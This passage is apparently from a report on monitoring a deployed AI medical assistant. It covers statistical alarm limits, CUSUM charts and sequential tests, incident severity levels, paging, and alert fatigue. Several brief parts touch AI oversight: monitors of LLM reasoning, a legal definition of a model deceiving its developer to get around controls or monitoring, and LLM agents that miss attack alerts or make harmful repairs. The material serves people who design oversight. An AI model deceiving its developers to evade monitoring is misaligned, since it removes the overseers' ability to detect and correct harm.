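At that point the chance of an alarm is about even, because the count is as likely to fall below its expected value as above it. A 90% chance requires about 750,000 conversations, which takes 18 hours on full traffic or 15 days on 5%. Small faults take far longer to detect, because the formula divides by the square of the extra rate. An update that raised dangerous advice from 2 to 3 in 10,000, a quarter of the original increase, would need 16 times as many conversations for an even chance of an alarm, or nearly six days on full traffic.

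Reducing false flags helps more than almost anything else. If a better classifier wrongly flagged 0.05% of harmless conversations instead of 0.5%, the normal number of flags would fall to about 680 a day, the positive predictive value would rise to 26%, and the update would raise the count by 14 standard deviations instead of five.

Real data are noisier than these sums assume. One worried parent may ask about the same fever six times, and a warning on television may prompt thousands of people to ask about the same drug. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that such interactions should be treated as a dependent process, because users adapt to earlier answers and those answers shape later prompts. Pan and colleagues measured the extra noise in 479 occasions when test cars in California left autonomous mode between 2017 and 2019. After adjusting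 for mileage and trend, they found that the monthly counts for Waymo varied about twice as much as independent events would. The counts for Pony AI varied about three times as much, and those for Cruise and Zoox only about 10% more. Waymo's apparent improvement over time was no longer distinguishable from zero once they accounted for the noise.

The figure for cars may not apply to chatbots, so the company would have to measure the excess variation in its own records. If it were threefold, detection would need three times as many conversations, about 1.1 million, and the five standard deviations would shrink to 2.9. If the flag rate also moves up or down by 2% from day to day because people ask different things, that adds a standard deviation of about 104 flags, and handling more conversations wouldn't reduce this percentage variation.

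Daily and weekly cycles are easier to deal with. The company can compare each hour with the same hour in earlier weeks or, better, compare the new version with the old one running at the same time. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) describes a test for comparing two versions this way. If 5% of traffic goes to the new version and the two versions are equally safe, each new flag has a 5% chance of coming from the new version at any time of day. With the faulty update, the share is about 5.3%. The test needs only about 5% more data than one against a perfectly known baseline. Once everyone has the new version, the company can no longer make this comparison unless it keeps a small group of users on the old one.

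### Adding up small excesses

A fixed daily limit ignores everything before today. Five slightly high days in a row count for nothing if none of them crosses the line. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which adds the excesses up:

*S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k), with an alarm when S_t exceeds h*

Here *x_t* is today's count in standard deviations above the baseline. Subtracting the allowance *k* every day keeps ordinary fluctuations from accumulating, and taking the maximum with zero prevents a run of good days from offsetting a later fault. *k* is usually half the shift that one wants to detect quickly. The limit *h* determines how often false alarms occur.

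Take the smaller fault, from 2 to 3 in 10,000. It adds about 90 flags a day, or 1.2 standard deviations. In this invented week the fault begins on day 3, and the chart uses *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5:

| Day | Flags | x | x − k | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,150 | −0.40 | −0.90 | 0 |
| 2 | 5,244 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 5,290 | 1.54 | 1.04 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 5,222 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.54 |
| 5 | 5,337 | 2.19 | 1.69 | 3.23 |
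| 6 | 5,258 | 1.10 | 0.60 | 3.83 |
| 7 | 5,308 | 1.79 | 1.29 | 5.12 |

The chart raises an alarm on day 7, although no single count came near the three-standard-deviation limit of 5,395. This run is a little lucky. On average, the CUSUM would take about 7 days to catch the fault and the fixed limit about 25. At 100 extra dangerous conversations a day, about 1,800 more would occur before the fixed limit caught the fault.

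Engineers compare charts by their average run length, the average number of readings before an alarm. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook on quality control, gives these for the same settings, with both charts watching for falls as well as rises:

| Shift in the average (standard deviations) | Fixed limit at 3 | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (every alarm is false) | 370 | 465 |
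| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1.02 | 1.69 |

The CUSUM is better than a fixed limit at detecting small shifts and raises fewer false alarms, but it is slower to detect large shifts. The original faulty update, a shift of five standard deviations, would almost always cross a fixed limit on the first day. The chapter recommends running the two charts together, and the only drawback is a few more false alarms.

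Run lengths are measured in readings, so a run length of 465 is 15 months for a daily chart but 19 days for an hourly one. A company with 50 daily indicators, each on its own chart, would get a false alarm about every nine days. Sidhu and colleagues expect that balancing sensitivity against the burden of alerts will get harder as AI systems and their monitors grow.

Small counts need their own arithmetic. With an average of 2 events per reading, the textbook shows, the usual limit of three standard deviations gives a false alarm every 60 readings, against 370 for a bell-shaped measurement. For counts, one version of the CUSUM adds up the raw numbers and takes *k* from the acceptable average *a* and the unacceptable one *b*:

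*k = (b − a) / ln(b/a)*

For the clinicians' review, which averages 7 on a normal day and 20 after the faulty update, *k* is about 12. The sum therefore tends to fall by about 5 on a normal day and rise by about 8 a day after the update.

Researchers have begun to apply CUSUM to machine learning. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to detect failing medical AI, describes how CUSUM was used to track declining performance on two sets of COVID-19 audio recordings. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) adapts CUSUM to check whether image classifiers' predicted probabilities still match how often the classifiers are right.

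### Looking again and again

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if it is run once. A company watching a new update wants to run it every hour. Each check could produce a false alarm, and the company stops at the first significant result, so the overall chance of a false alarm rises with the number of checks. It rises more slowly than it would with unrelated tests, because each check reuses most of the earlier data. According to *Sequential Analysis*, a textbook chapter, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14% after 5 equally spaced checks, 37% after 100 (just over four days of hourly checks) and 53% after 1,000.

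Lindon and colleagues found that Netflix developers were repeatedly running tests meant for a single use in order to catch problems early. The researchers simulated 100 comparisons between two identical versions, testing after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. Two standard tests at the 5% level raised 64 and 57 false alarms, while a sequential test, designed for repeated checking, raised none.

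One remedy is to fix the number of looks beforehand and use a stricter significance level at each one. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* recounts how McPherson worked this out for medical trials. Ten looks at an unadjusted 5% level raised the overall error rate to nearly 20%, and using a 1.07% level at each look brought it back to 5%. McPherson also insisted that researchers specify the number and timing of looks in the protocol.

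Other tests allow any number of looks at the data. Lindon and colleagues trace the literature on them back at least to the statistician Abraham Wald's work of 1945. One way to build such a test is to start a score at 1 and, after each conversation, multiply it by the probability of the result if the update has tripled the danger, divided by its probability if nothing has changed. If the update is sound, the score has an expected value of 1 at every point. Because the score also can't go below zero, an alarm set at 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever going off falsely for a given release, no matter how often anyone checks. With the faulty update, the score would reach 20 in about six hours on average. A company willing to accept only 1 false alarm in 1,000 releases would set the alarm at 1,000, which the faulty update would reach in about 14 hours.

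This works well in the days after a release, when the possible start of the fault is known, but poorly for long-term monitoring, because ten days without a fault lower the score so much that a fault starting on the eleventh would need about ten more days to bring it back up. The CUSUM uses the same kind of ratio, but its score never falls below its starting point, so it responds quickly to a fault that starts late but will eventually raise a false alarm.

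Sequential tests can detect problems within seconds when events are plentiful. At Netflix, one test took 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped films from playing on several kinds of device, and another took 65 seconds to detect slower starts. The earlier method would have needed 30 minutes or more. The assistant's provider can't expect anything like this speed, because dangerous medical advice is rare and mixed in with thousands of false flags.

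*Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (2023) compares several ways to monitor a model's accuracy. CUSUM-type schemes kept the false alarm rate close to the intended 5%, while repeated testing without correction raised far too many false alarms. When the monitor was supposed to report only larger changes, other schemes did better, including an ordinary test with a properly corrected significance level.

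Verified answers are usually scarce for language models. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) have a second model judge most answers, then correct its bias using a few that humans have checked. The company sets how far the average error may rise above normal, and the method limits the chance of ever raising an alarm while the error stays within that tolerance. They tested the method on a small question-answering model, with one checked answer and 15 unchecked ones per step. From step 200, they gave the model questions it was likely to get wrong. The average error passed the tolerated level at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500, compared with about step 530 when they used only the checked answers.

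The second model therefore shortened the 250-step delay by about 30 steps. A stronger judge helped more. The average alarm came at step 450 with GPT-4.1, compared with step 509 with the weakest judge. These delays are long for a method whose standard setting tolerated up to a 25% chance of a false alarm. They are partly due to the method averaging the error over the whole period since monitoring began, so 200 good steps diluted the bad ones. A company using the method would benefit from restarting the average with every update.

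A monitor's detection delay can mislead if it leaves out the unsafe sequences that the monitor never catches. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) scores monitors that follow a conversation or a chain of reasoning as it unfolds. It defines the false-alarm rate as the share of safe sequences that the monitor flags, and the detection delay as the average fraction of a sequence that passes before a correct alarm, so missed sequences don't count towards the delay. A monitor that reacted only to the most blatant cases could have a very short delay, so anyone comparing monitors also needs to know what share of unsafe sequences each one misses.

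### Events that need no statistics

Some events are so grave that a single occurrence justifies intervention, and waiting to estimate their frequency would be indefensible. The cost rule leads to the same conclusion, because raising L from 20 to 20,000 lowers the threshold from 5% to 0.005%, and almost any credible report exceeds that.

A provider could adopt legal definitions of incidents as triggers for its own action, separately from any duty to report them. Sidhu and colleagues set out the main ones. The EU AI Act's "serious incidents" include a death, serious harm to someone's health, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, also covers a kind of deception that may precede any harm. A model's deception of its developer counts if it is used to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, occurs outside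 a test meant to provoke it, and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Near misses belong on the list too. If the assistant suggests a lethal dose for a baby and the pharmacist refuses to fill it, nobody is hurt, but the fault is as serious as if the pharmacist had missed it. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk industries routinely collect near misses, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

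A single-event trigger needs a precise definition because base rates matter here too. A trigger such as "the classifier flags a potentially fatal dose" might go off many times a day, nearly always wrongly, and staff would soon ignore it. A user's death alone would also be a poor trigger, because among a million conversations a day, some users who ask about their medicines will die of the illness they were asking about. A workable trigger for the assistant might be one clinician's confirmation that an answer could have killed or seriously injured the user, plus any sign that someone followed it. The clinician's check takes minutes, so the company shouldn't wait for proof that the answer caused the injury, which may take months.

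### Warning and action levels

With only one threshold, a company must choose between doing nothing and doing something drastic, so most monitoring plans need at least two. At the warning level the company investigates more closely, and at the action level it must decide whether to restrict the system. Under the cost rule, the warning level requires less evidence because ten more hours of clinicians' time costs much less than withdrawing an update. Pan and colleagues recommend a similar series of steps for AI agents, from extra logging through pausing and human confirmation to blocking an action or isolating the system.

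For the medical line, the company might write:

| Reading | Level | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| More than 5,323 flags in a day (2 standard deviations) | Warning | Clinicians read another 200 flags the same day |
| More than 5,395 flags in a day (3 standard deviations), or a CUSUM above 5 | Action | Someone decides whether to withdraw the latest update |
| 15 or more of 200 flags confirmed as dangerous | Action | The same |
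| One confirmed answer that could have killed or seriously injured a user who followed it | Action | The same, without waiting for the daily count |

If the baseline is right and the noise is no worse than assumed, the warning would give a false alarm about once every 44 days and the fixed action limit about once every two years. The limit of 15 confirmed flags would give one about once every 200 days. On a day with the faulty update, the chance of crossing 5,395 is about 97%. If the data were noisier, the company would have to raise the limits or accept more false alarms.

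The third column matters as much as the first, because a reading is of little use if nobody has to act on it. How quickly someone must act is a separate choice, and some operations teams base it on how fast a service is using up its permitted errors.

### Recalibrating after a change

A limit of 5,395 is correct only for the model, classifier and users that produced the baseline. If the company retrains the classifier and it wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless conversations instead of 0.5%, normal flags fall to about 4,179 a day. The faulty update would then raise the count only to about 4,538, which is below the old limit.

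*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) reports the effect of skipping this step. The experiment used a conformal method, which returns a set of candidate answers meant to leave out the right one at most 10% of the time. The researchers replaced a language model with a smaller one. The miss rate averaged 9.9% when they calibrated the new model on fresh data, but 16.4% when they kept the old model's scores, even though the method and the target were the same.

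A baseline set from fresh data can hide a fault. If the company uses the first week after the faulty update, it will treat 5,537 flags a day as normal. Before accepting a new baseline, the company should have clinicians check a sample, because the number of dangerous answers they confirm shows whether the new level is acceptable. Xie writes that when a detector finds a real change in the system's behavior, the company may have to suspend its old guarantees and rebuild them.

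A baseline that updates itself can hide slow decline in the same way. Suppose the company compares each day with the average of the previous 30, and a worsening fault raises the daily count by 5 flags each day. The count stays about 78 above the moving average, roughly one standard deviation, so it will rarely cross the three-standard-deviation limit. After 72 days the assistant is doing as much extra harm as it did after the faulty update. The company would detect the decline if it also compared each day with a fixed baseline from a period that clinicians have checked.

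New baselines are also uncertain. According to the textbook on control charts, limits based on an estimated standard deviation are too narrow about half the time, which produces more false alarms than planned. In its example, a chart related to the CUSUM and based on 100 past observations needed limits about 15% wider to give 90% confidence in the intended run length between false alarms. After a repair, it makes sense to make the chart more sensitive for a while, since the repair may not have worked. Starting the CUSUM at half of *h* instead of zero cuts the average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 readings to 6.4, while the run length between false alarms falls only from 465 to 430.

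All this assumes that someone knows about the change, and a clinic that reaches the assistant over the internet may not. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap way to detect unannounced changes from outside by tracking the probabilities that a model assigns to its words. The researchers flagged a change only if it was large both in absolute terms and compared with that service's usual variation. They found 37 suspected changes across 29 services from 7 providers, and 34 of them affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same. The researchers had no record of actual changes to check these against. Two of the providers they contacted said they couldn't share details, though one added that it makes changes regularly. A deployer with its own thresholds therefore needs either a promise from the provider to announce changes or a detector of this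 kind.

### Moving a threshold after it has been crossed

A company can use recalibration to justify moving a limit, and the temptation is strongest just after a reading has crossed it. If the count reaches 5,537 against a limit of 5,395, engineers defending a release may argue that the limit was too strict, or that last week's public holiday distorted the data. If they raise the limit to 5,600, the daily chance of catching the same fault falls from 97% to about 20%. The false-alarm rate they calculated beforehand also no longer applies, because a limit that moves whenever a reading crosses it has no fixed error rate.

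Some limits are wrong, and a company that could never loosen one would soon be ignoring its alarms. The cost rule helps to identify which changes are justified. A limit should move if C, L, the baseline or the noise turns out to differ from what the company assumed, and the company can check each of these. If clinicians read 200 flags after the alarm and confirm 7, the extra flags were harmless and the company has grounds to revise the baseline, but it has no such grounds if they confirm 20. McPherson's advice about trials, to settle the rules before seeing the data, applies here too. A new limit should apply only to later readings, and the alarm that prompted it should still get the response that the old limit required.

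## From alert to responder

The faulty update went live at midnight. Twenty-four hours later, the company's count of flags is 5,537, and at 01:00 a program compares it with the limits and raises an alert. If the alert waits in a queue until an engineer opens it at 09:00, the update will cause another 133 or so dangerous conversations. The company can decide most of the response in advance to avoid this delay.

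### Grouping and grading the alert

The count has crossed both the warning limit and the action limit, so one fault has produced two alerts. Large systems produce far more, because monitoring software treats each combination of rule and machine as a separate alert. *AlertGuardian* (Yu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) studied a large internet company with more than 200 systems. Over 70% of them raised at least 200 alerts a minute on average, and some raised tens of thousands a day without any failure.

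Teams usually start by merging alerts that share an indicator, a release and a time, so that the responder gets one message with the others attached. But merging can hide a second fault. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which AI agents run live web applications while faults keep arriving. Between 39% and 76% of its alerts fitted more than one active fault, depending on the application. Anthropic's three bugs of 2025 overlapped in a similar way. A merged alert should therefore list the alerts it contains, and nobody should close it until all of them have stopped.

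Next the alert gets a severity level, which reflects both how bad the harm would be and how strong the evidence is. For the medical line, the company might use this table, with all deadlines running from the alert:

| Level | Reading | Alert | Acknowledge within | Decide within | Default action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One confirmed answer that could have killed or seriously injured a user who followed it | Page an engineer, a clinician and an incident lead | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | The assistant stops answering questions about doses |
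| 2 | More than 5,395 flags in a day, a CUSUM above 5, or 15 of 200 flags confirmed | Page an engineer and a clinician | 15 minutes | 2 hours | The latest update is off and the previous version is back |
| 3 | More than 5,323 flags in a day | Ticket | 4 working hours | End of the working day | The alert rises to level 2 |
| 4 | A confirmed answer that is wrong but harmless | Ticket | Next working day | 2 weeks | The case goes to the head of medical safety's monthly review |

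Withdrawal is a reasonable default at level 2 even though the alert could be false. If 1 update in 50 is faulty, as assumed earlier, a first-day count of 5,395 puts the probability of a fault at about 22%, well above the 5% at which withdrawal becomes worthwhile.

Software should assign the level from the table so that responders don't have to debate it during an incident. A responder should be able to raise the level alone but need a second person's agreement to lower it. A missing count also needs a level, because otherwise a broken monitor can be mistaken for an absence of incidents. These levels are the company's own. Sidhu and colleagues point out that AI has no standard classification of incidents, so one provider's level 2 may be another's level 4.

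### Page or ticket

A page wakes someone up, while a ticket waits for working hours. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter of its handbook on site reliability engineering (running large services), treats these as the only two valid ways to get a person to act and gives the best-known rule for choosing between them.

The rule starts from a service level objective, or SLO, such as "99.9% of requests succeed over 30 days". The remaining 0.1% is the error budget, the number of failures the service may have. The burn rate is the current error rate divided by the permitted one, so a burn rate of 1 uses up the budget exactly at the end of the month. As 30 days have 720 hours,

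*share of budget used = burn rate × hours / 720*

One hour at 14.4 times the sustainable rate therefore uses 14.4/720, or 2%. Google suggests these starting values:

| Budget used | Over | Burn rate | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 hour | 14.4 | Page |
| 5% | 6 hours | 6 | Page |
| 10% | 3 days | 1 | Ticket |

Suppose the assistant's provider promises that 99.9% of conversations will run without a technical failure. With 30 million conversations a month, the budget is 30,000 failures. At a burn rate of 14.4, 1.44% of conversations fail, or about 600 an hour, which would use up the budget in 50 hours. A total outage has a burn rate of 1,000 and would trigger the page in under a minute.

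Simpler alerting rules do worse. A service that alerted whenever its error rate over ten minutes exceeded 0.1% could raise 144 alerts a day and still meet its target. Requiring errors to persist before alerting can miss serious outages. In Google's example, a service fails completely for five minutes out of every ten. With a ten-minute waiting period, the alert never goes off, although each failure uses almost 12% of the month's error budget.

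Google also recommends checking a second window one-twelfth as long. The page then goes out only if the burn rate exceeds 14.4 over both the past hour and the past five minutes, and it stops about five minutes after the errors do. Without the short window, it could continue for almost an hour after the repair.

The rule has limits even for ordinary services. If a service gets 10 requests an hour, a single failure uses 13.9% of its monthly budget and pages someone. With a target of 90%, a total outage uses only 1.4% of the budget in an hour, so the one-hour page can never go off.

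For AI systems, the rule suits failures that a program can count immediately and that the provider can accept a certain number of each month, such as failed requests, slow replies, broken tool calls, or output in a format that other software rejects. Wrongly refused requests might also qualify if the provider can measure them reliably.

Error budgets don't suit dangerous advice, because nobody has agreed how much of it is allowable. If the company applied its 99.9% target, it would allow 1,000 conversations with dangerous medical advice a day. The faulty update causes 600, a burn rate of 0.6, so it would trigger neither a page nor a ticket. If the company instead set the budget at the normal 200 a day, the update would use it up at three times the sustainable rate. Google's rule calls for only a ticket at that rate, and normal operation would stay around the ticket threshold all month. Both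 calculations also require the true number of dangerous conversations, but the company has only a count of flags, most of which are wrong.

An error budget also counts all failures equally, although one lethal dose matters more than a hundred slightly wrong ones. Engineers with budget left at the end of the month can take more risks with releases, which would be indefensible when the failures are dangerous doses. For harmful content, the company should page on the limits and single-event triggers it has already set.

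### Reaching a person and naming a lead

At 01:00 the level 2 alert pages the engineer on call. If the engineer doesn't acknowledge it within 15 minutes, the system pages a second engineer, and after another 15 minutes a manager. About 4 more dangerous conversations take place during each 15-minute delay. The second engineer should not depend on the same phone network or the same office login as the first, or one breakdown will keep both from responding.

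Acknowledging a page shows only that someone has seen it. The work starts when the responder opens an incident, with one record and one channel for everyone involved, and names a lead. The lead assigns tasks, tracks deadlines and keeps others informed. At level 1, the lead shouldn't also do the repair. A simple rule is that the first responder leads until someone else explicitly takes over. Otherwise, two engineers may each assume the other has called the clinician.

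### Incidents in Microsoft's AI services

The fullest evidence on how this process works for AI comes from Microsoft. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the 38.3% figure that Sidhu and colleagues cite. The study compares hundreds of thousands of generative AI incidents, recorded in Microsoft's internal database between June 2020 and February 2024, with an equal number from other cloud services. Two of the researchers also classified by hand a selection of high-severity incidents that had a detailed account of the cause.

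| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported by people | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 monitor-reported incidents | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Average time to mitigate (normalised units) | 1.12 | 0.65 |

AI incidents took about 1.7 times as long to mitigate by these averages, though the paper also gives 1.83 times. They took longer at every severity level and with every kind of fix. Incidents that monitors detected ended sooner than those that people reported. One reason is that a monitor's ticket identifies the failing service, so 90.7% of these tickets went to the right team the first time. By contrast, 14.3% of the AI incidents that people reported had to be transferred to another team.

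The comparison doesn't prove that more monitors would shorten incidents, because monitors probably catch the familiar faults that are easiest to fix. The data come from one company, Microsoft, which withheld the actual counts and times, and 45.9% of the AI services were still in development or preview. The data end in early 2024, so today's monitors may be better.

About half of the high-severity AI incidents (49.8%) involved degraded performance, which burn-rate alerts handle well. Another 35.7% were failed deployments. The remaining 14.5% were invalid outputs, including poor answers and malfunctioning content filters. Users often reported these, so the assistant's provider needs a way for people to trigger a page. A support agent who reads a complaint about an infant's dose should be able to open a level 1 incident directly. Microsoft's figures suggest that this needn't overwhelm the engineers,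 since people's reports about AI services were false less often than the monitors' alerts.

### Alert fatigue

People who get too many useless alerts tend to respond slowly or stop responding. The international standard for medical alarms, quoted in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, links alarm fatigue to a "delayed, inadequate, inappropriate, or absent" response. In intensive care, fewer than 23% of alarms require intervention.

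The best measurements also come from hospitals. In 2015 Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, reported on 36 nurses whom they had filmed for 210 hours at a children's hospital. There were 5,070 alarms. Among alarms about a patient's condition, 87.1% in intensive care and 99.0% on the ordinary ward needed no action. The researchers then measured how long nurses outside the room took to respond to potentially critical alarms, depending on how many useless ones the same patient's monitor had produced in the previous two hours:

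| Useless alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care (modelled minutes) | Ward (modelled minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| 30–79 | 5.3 | 11.5 |
| 80 or more | 8.5 | 15.6 |

The sample was too small to adjust for workload, so part of the delay may come from nurses being busier when alarms are frequent. In the raw ward figures, the median response was slightly faster after 80 or more useless alarms (8.3 minutes) than after few (9.8 minutes). But the slowest quarter of responses took more than 57 minutes after that many useless alarms, compared with about 18 minutes after few. If fatigue was the cause on the ward, it made a minority of responses much slower.

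A larger 2017 study by the same group complicates the explanation. AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017), a US government summary, gives a mean response time of over 10 minutes, with fewer than 1% of alarms needing action. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* adds that response times rose by 15% with each hour of a shift. The researchers suggested that long-term exposure to useless alarms may matter more than exposure in the past few hours. However, nurses still distinguished between alarms, responding to those for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes and to others in 10.4 minutes. This is a good reason to give level 1 pages their own sound and to keep them rare.

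The assistant's action limits should cause a false page only once every four or five months, if the noise is no worse than assumed. That rate becomes a problem when the same engineer also answers pages for fifty other indicators. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) proposes a useful warning sign, the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision. A company can set a limit for that share, as for any other indicator.

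### Filters and models that read alerts

The oldest remedy is suppression, in which software discards alerts that match a rule. Yu and colleagues found that two earlier methods also discarded some critical alerts. One dropped repeats within a minute, and the other kept only one alert from each cluster. Their own filter adds an artificial alert every minute, learns which real alerts tend to appear alongside it, and removes them because they are probably constant background noise.

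Filtering cut alerts on one gaming platform from 300,000 to about 15,000 a day. With a language model summarising the rest, the average recovery time fell from 156 minutes to 21. This was a before-and-after comparison on one system, and other things may have changed. In an AI system, a model fault that nobody notices for a week raises the same alert every day, so the filter may learn to treat it as noise. A company could guard against this by exempting its action limits from filtering and having someone review a random sample of suppressed alerts.

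Engineers at the company accepted 375 of the 1,174 changes to alert rules that a model proposed (32%). They accepted about 80% of the proposals to remove duplicate rules but only around a tenth of those to silence alerts at certain times.

A newer remedy has a language model investigate each alert and decide whether a person needs to see it. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested this on 1,247 security alerts, 225 of them from a simulated attack. The models could search the surrounding logs. Five common ways of organising the investigation each missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts, or about 91 of 225. When a search found nothing, the models often treated this as evidence that nothing was wrong. Having a model review its own decisions made the results worse. One method corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct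 ones to wrong ones.

The researchers then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it from a separate context, and a third judges between them, requiring stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. The system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts, about 7, and passed 18.4% of all alerts to people. The improvement is large, but the researchers designed the system after studying failures on the same alerts. The test was also easier than it looks, because two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. Anyone who knew this could have beaten the system by escalating every alert from those two rules.

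Models are less dependable at making repairs. In Tian and colleagues' benchmark, the best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. Agents often grouped the alerts correctly and found the cause, but almost never completed a repair while the fault was active. The test was hard because faults lasted only 4 to 12 minutes and about six were active at once. Agents did better in Fu, Drabla and colleagues' *Incident-Arena* (2026), where they handled one incident at a time and had an hour for each. The best agent repaired 64.3% of incidents, and the failures included repairs that damaged something else. Fu and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 39.5% to 62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid recovery action.

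For now, models seem most useful for briefing the responder. Adobe's system, described in *Agentic Observability* (2026), collects the logs, the relevant runbook and details of the latest release, and leaves high-risk operations under human oversight. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a message that opens with the severity and a plain explanation, then lists evidence labelled by source. Language models' estimates of their own confidence are unreliable, so the system calculates confidence with fixed rules, using the share of the agent's searches that succeeded. That share doesn't measure whether the conclusion is right.

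### Who can judge a model's behaviour

Different incidents require responders with different knowledge. An infrastructure engineer can see from a graph that flags have risen and can restore the previous version, but probably can't tell whether a dose of paracetamol is safe for a baby weighing 6 kg. That requires a clinician. Someone who knows the company's content policy has to judge whether a filter is broken or is correctly blocking a new kind of request. If harmful answers come from a few accounts with strangely worded prompts, a security specialist may recognise an attack.

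The engineer is still necessary because strange behaviour can have a mundane cause. Chen and colleagues mention faulty graphics processors that made a model produce gibberish. A policy expert working alone could spend hours rewriting the model's instructions when the hardware was at fault. The company therefore pages an engineer and a clinician together at levels 1 and 2.

Few organisations seem to work this way yet. *AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that most monitoring still focuses on technical measures such as speed and accuracy. The paper's own framework, based on workshops with Swedish companies and public agencies, gives domain experts, business owners and legal officers defined duties in daily operation.

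A runbook is a written guide to one kind of alert, and it lets the responder start before the experts arrive. For the medical line it might contain:

1. What the alert measures, its baseline, and the usual innocent causes, such as a news story about a drug.
2. A list of everything that changed in the past 48 hours, including the model, the classifier, the filters and the server settings.
3. Instructions for drawing 200 random flags for the clinician, with the counts to expect on a normal day and with a fault like this one.
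4. The names and numbers of the clinician, the policy expert and the security specialist on call.
5. The exact commands for each permitted restriction, and a check that it has worked.
6. The conditions for closing the incident, and a reminder to keep the logs and leave the limits alone.

Microsoft's incidents ended sooner when the ticket came with such a guide, though guides tend to exist for problems that engineers have already solved. In an intensive care study, *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, the share of alarms that nurses responded to effectively rose modestly, from 38.9% to 46.9%, after they received a manual.

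### Drills and the times worth measuring

Runbooks go out of date as commands change and people leave, and a drill is an easy way to check them. The company could replay the faulty update's flags on a test copy of the system and page the on-call engineer at night without warning. In another drill, the first engineer could deliberately not answer, to test the escalation. In a third, everyone could let the two-hour deadline pass, to check that the default action happens. The company must keep artificial flags out of its baseline and make sure they don't hide real ones.

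Drills tend to make responders look better than they are. In the 2015 study, four of the 36 nurses said they had responded faster because of the cameras. A few successful drills are also weak evidence, because even after twelve monthly drills without a missed page, the true rate of missed pages could still be more than one in five.

Four times are worth recording for drills and real incidents alike. The last column assumes that the responders use all the time that level 2 allows:

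| Time | From | To | Original example | With the severity table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | The fault begins | The alert | 25 hours | 25 hours |
| Acknowledge | The alert | A named person accepts it | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Decide | Acceptance | A decision or the default action | 6 hours | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Restore | The decision | Users have a sound version again | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
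| Total | | | 32 hours | 27.5 hours |
| Extra dangerous conversations | | | 533 | 458 |

Detection takes 25 of the remaining 27.5 hours. If the company replaced the daily count with the sequential test, which finds this fault in about six hours on average, the total would drop to 8.5 hours and about 142 extra dangerous conversations. A company that starts its clock at the alert would record the incident as lasting 2.5 hours, omitting the detection time.

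The choice of when to stop the clock also matters. Tian and colleagues count a repair only once the symptoms have gone and stayed away, and Fu and colleagues check that the repair still works after a restart of the service.

Averages can also mislead. On the children's ward, the median alone would have suggested that nurses coped slightly better with more alarms. Tian and colleagues calculate each median only over the faults that reached that stage, so agents can appear to locate faults faster than they detect them. A company that averages only its closed incidents has the same problem, because the ones still open are often the slowest. At Microsoft, low-severity AI incidents took the longest because they often sat unresolved. The company should therefore report the median alongside its slowest tenth of responses, the number of missed deadlines and the age of every open incident.

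## Who may stop the system, and whether a dashboard alone is monitoring

By 02:00 on the night of the alert, the count is over the action limit, the engineer has answered the page, and the clinician is finding dangerous answers among the flags. Users remain at risk until someone withdraws the update. If only a manager may do that, and the manager wakes up at 08:00, about 100 extra dangerous conversations will take place while the engineer and the clinician watch the readings. Whether the company is monitoring its assistant depends on how monitoring is defined.

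### Three definitions of monitoring

Rao and colleagues define monitoring as "any type of measurement", such as tracking, evaluation or data collection. They list three purposes, all of which involve finding something out: validating that a system works as expected in real use, tracking unforeseen outputs, and identifying unexpected consequences of using it in new settings. Under this definition, a dashboard counts as monitoring even if nobody is allowed to act on it, and arguably even if nobody looks at it.

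The EU AI Act's definition in Article 3(25), which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in its online copy of Article 72, is narrower because it gives monitoring a purpose. The provider must review experience with its system to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. A dashboard that nobody reads does not meet this definition, because nobody is reviewing that experience. But the definition covers only identifying the need, so a reviewer who spots the faulty update and emails a manager who never replies seems to have satisfied it.

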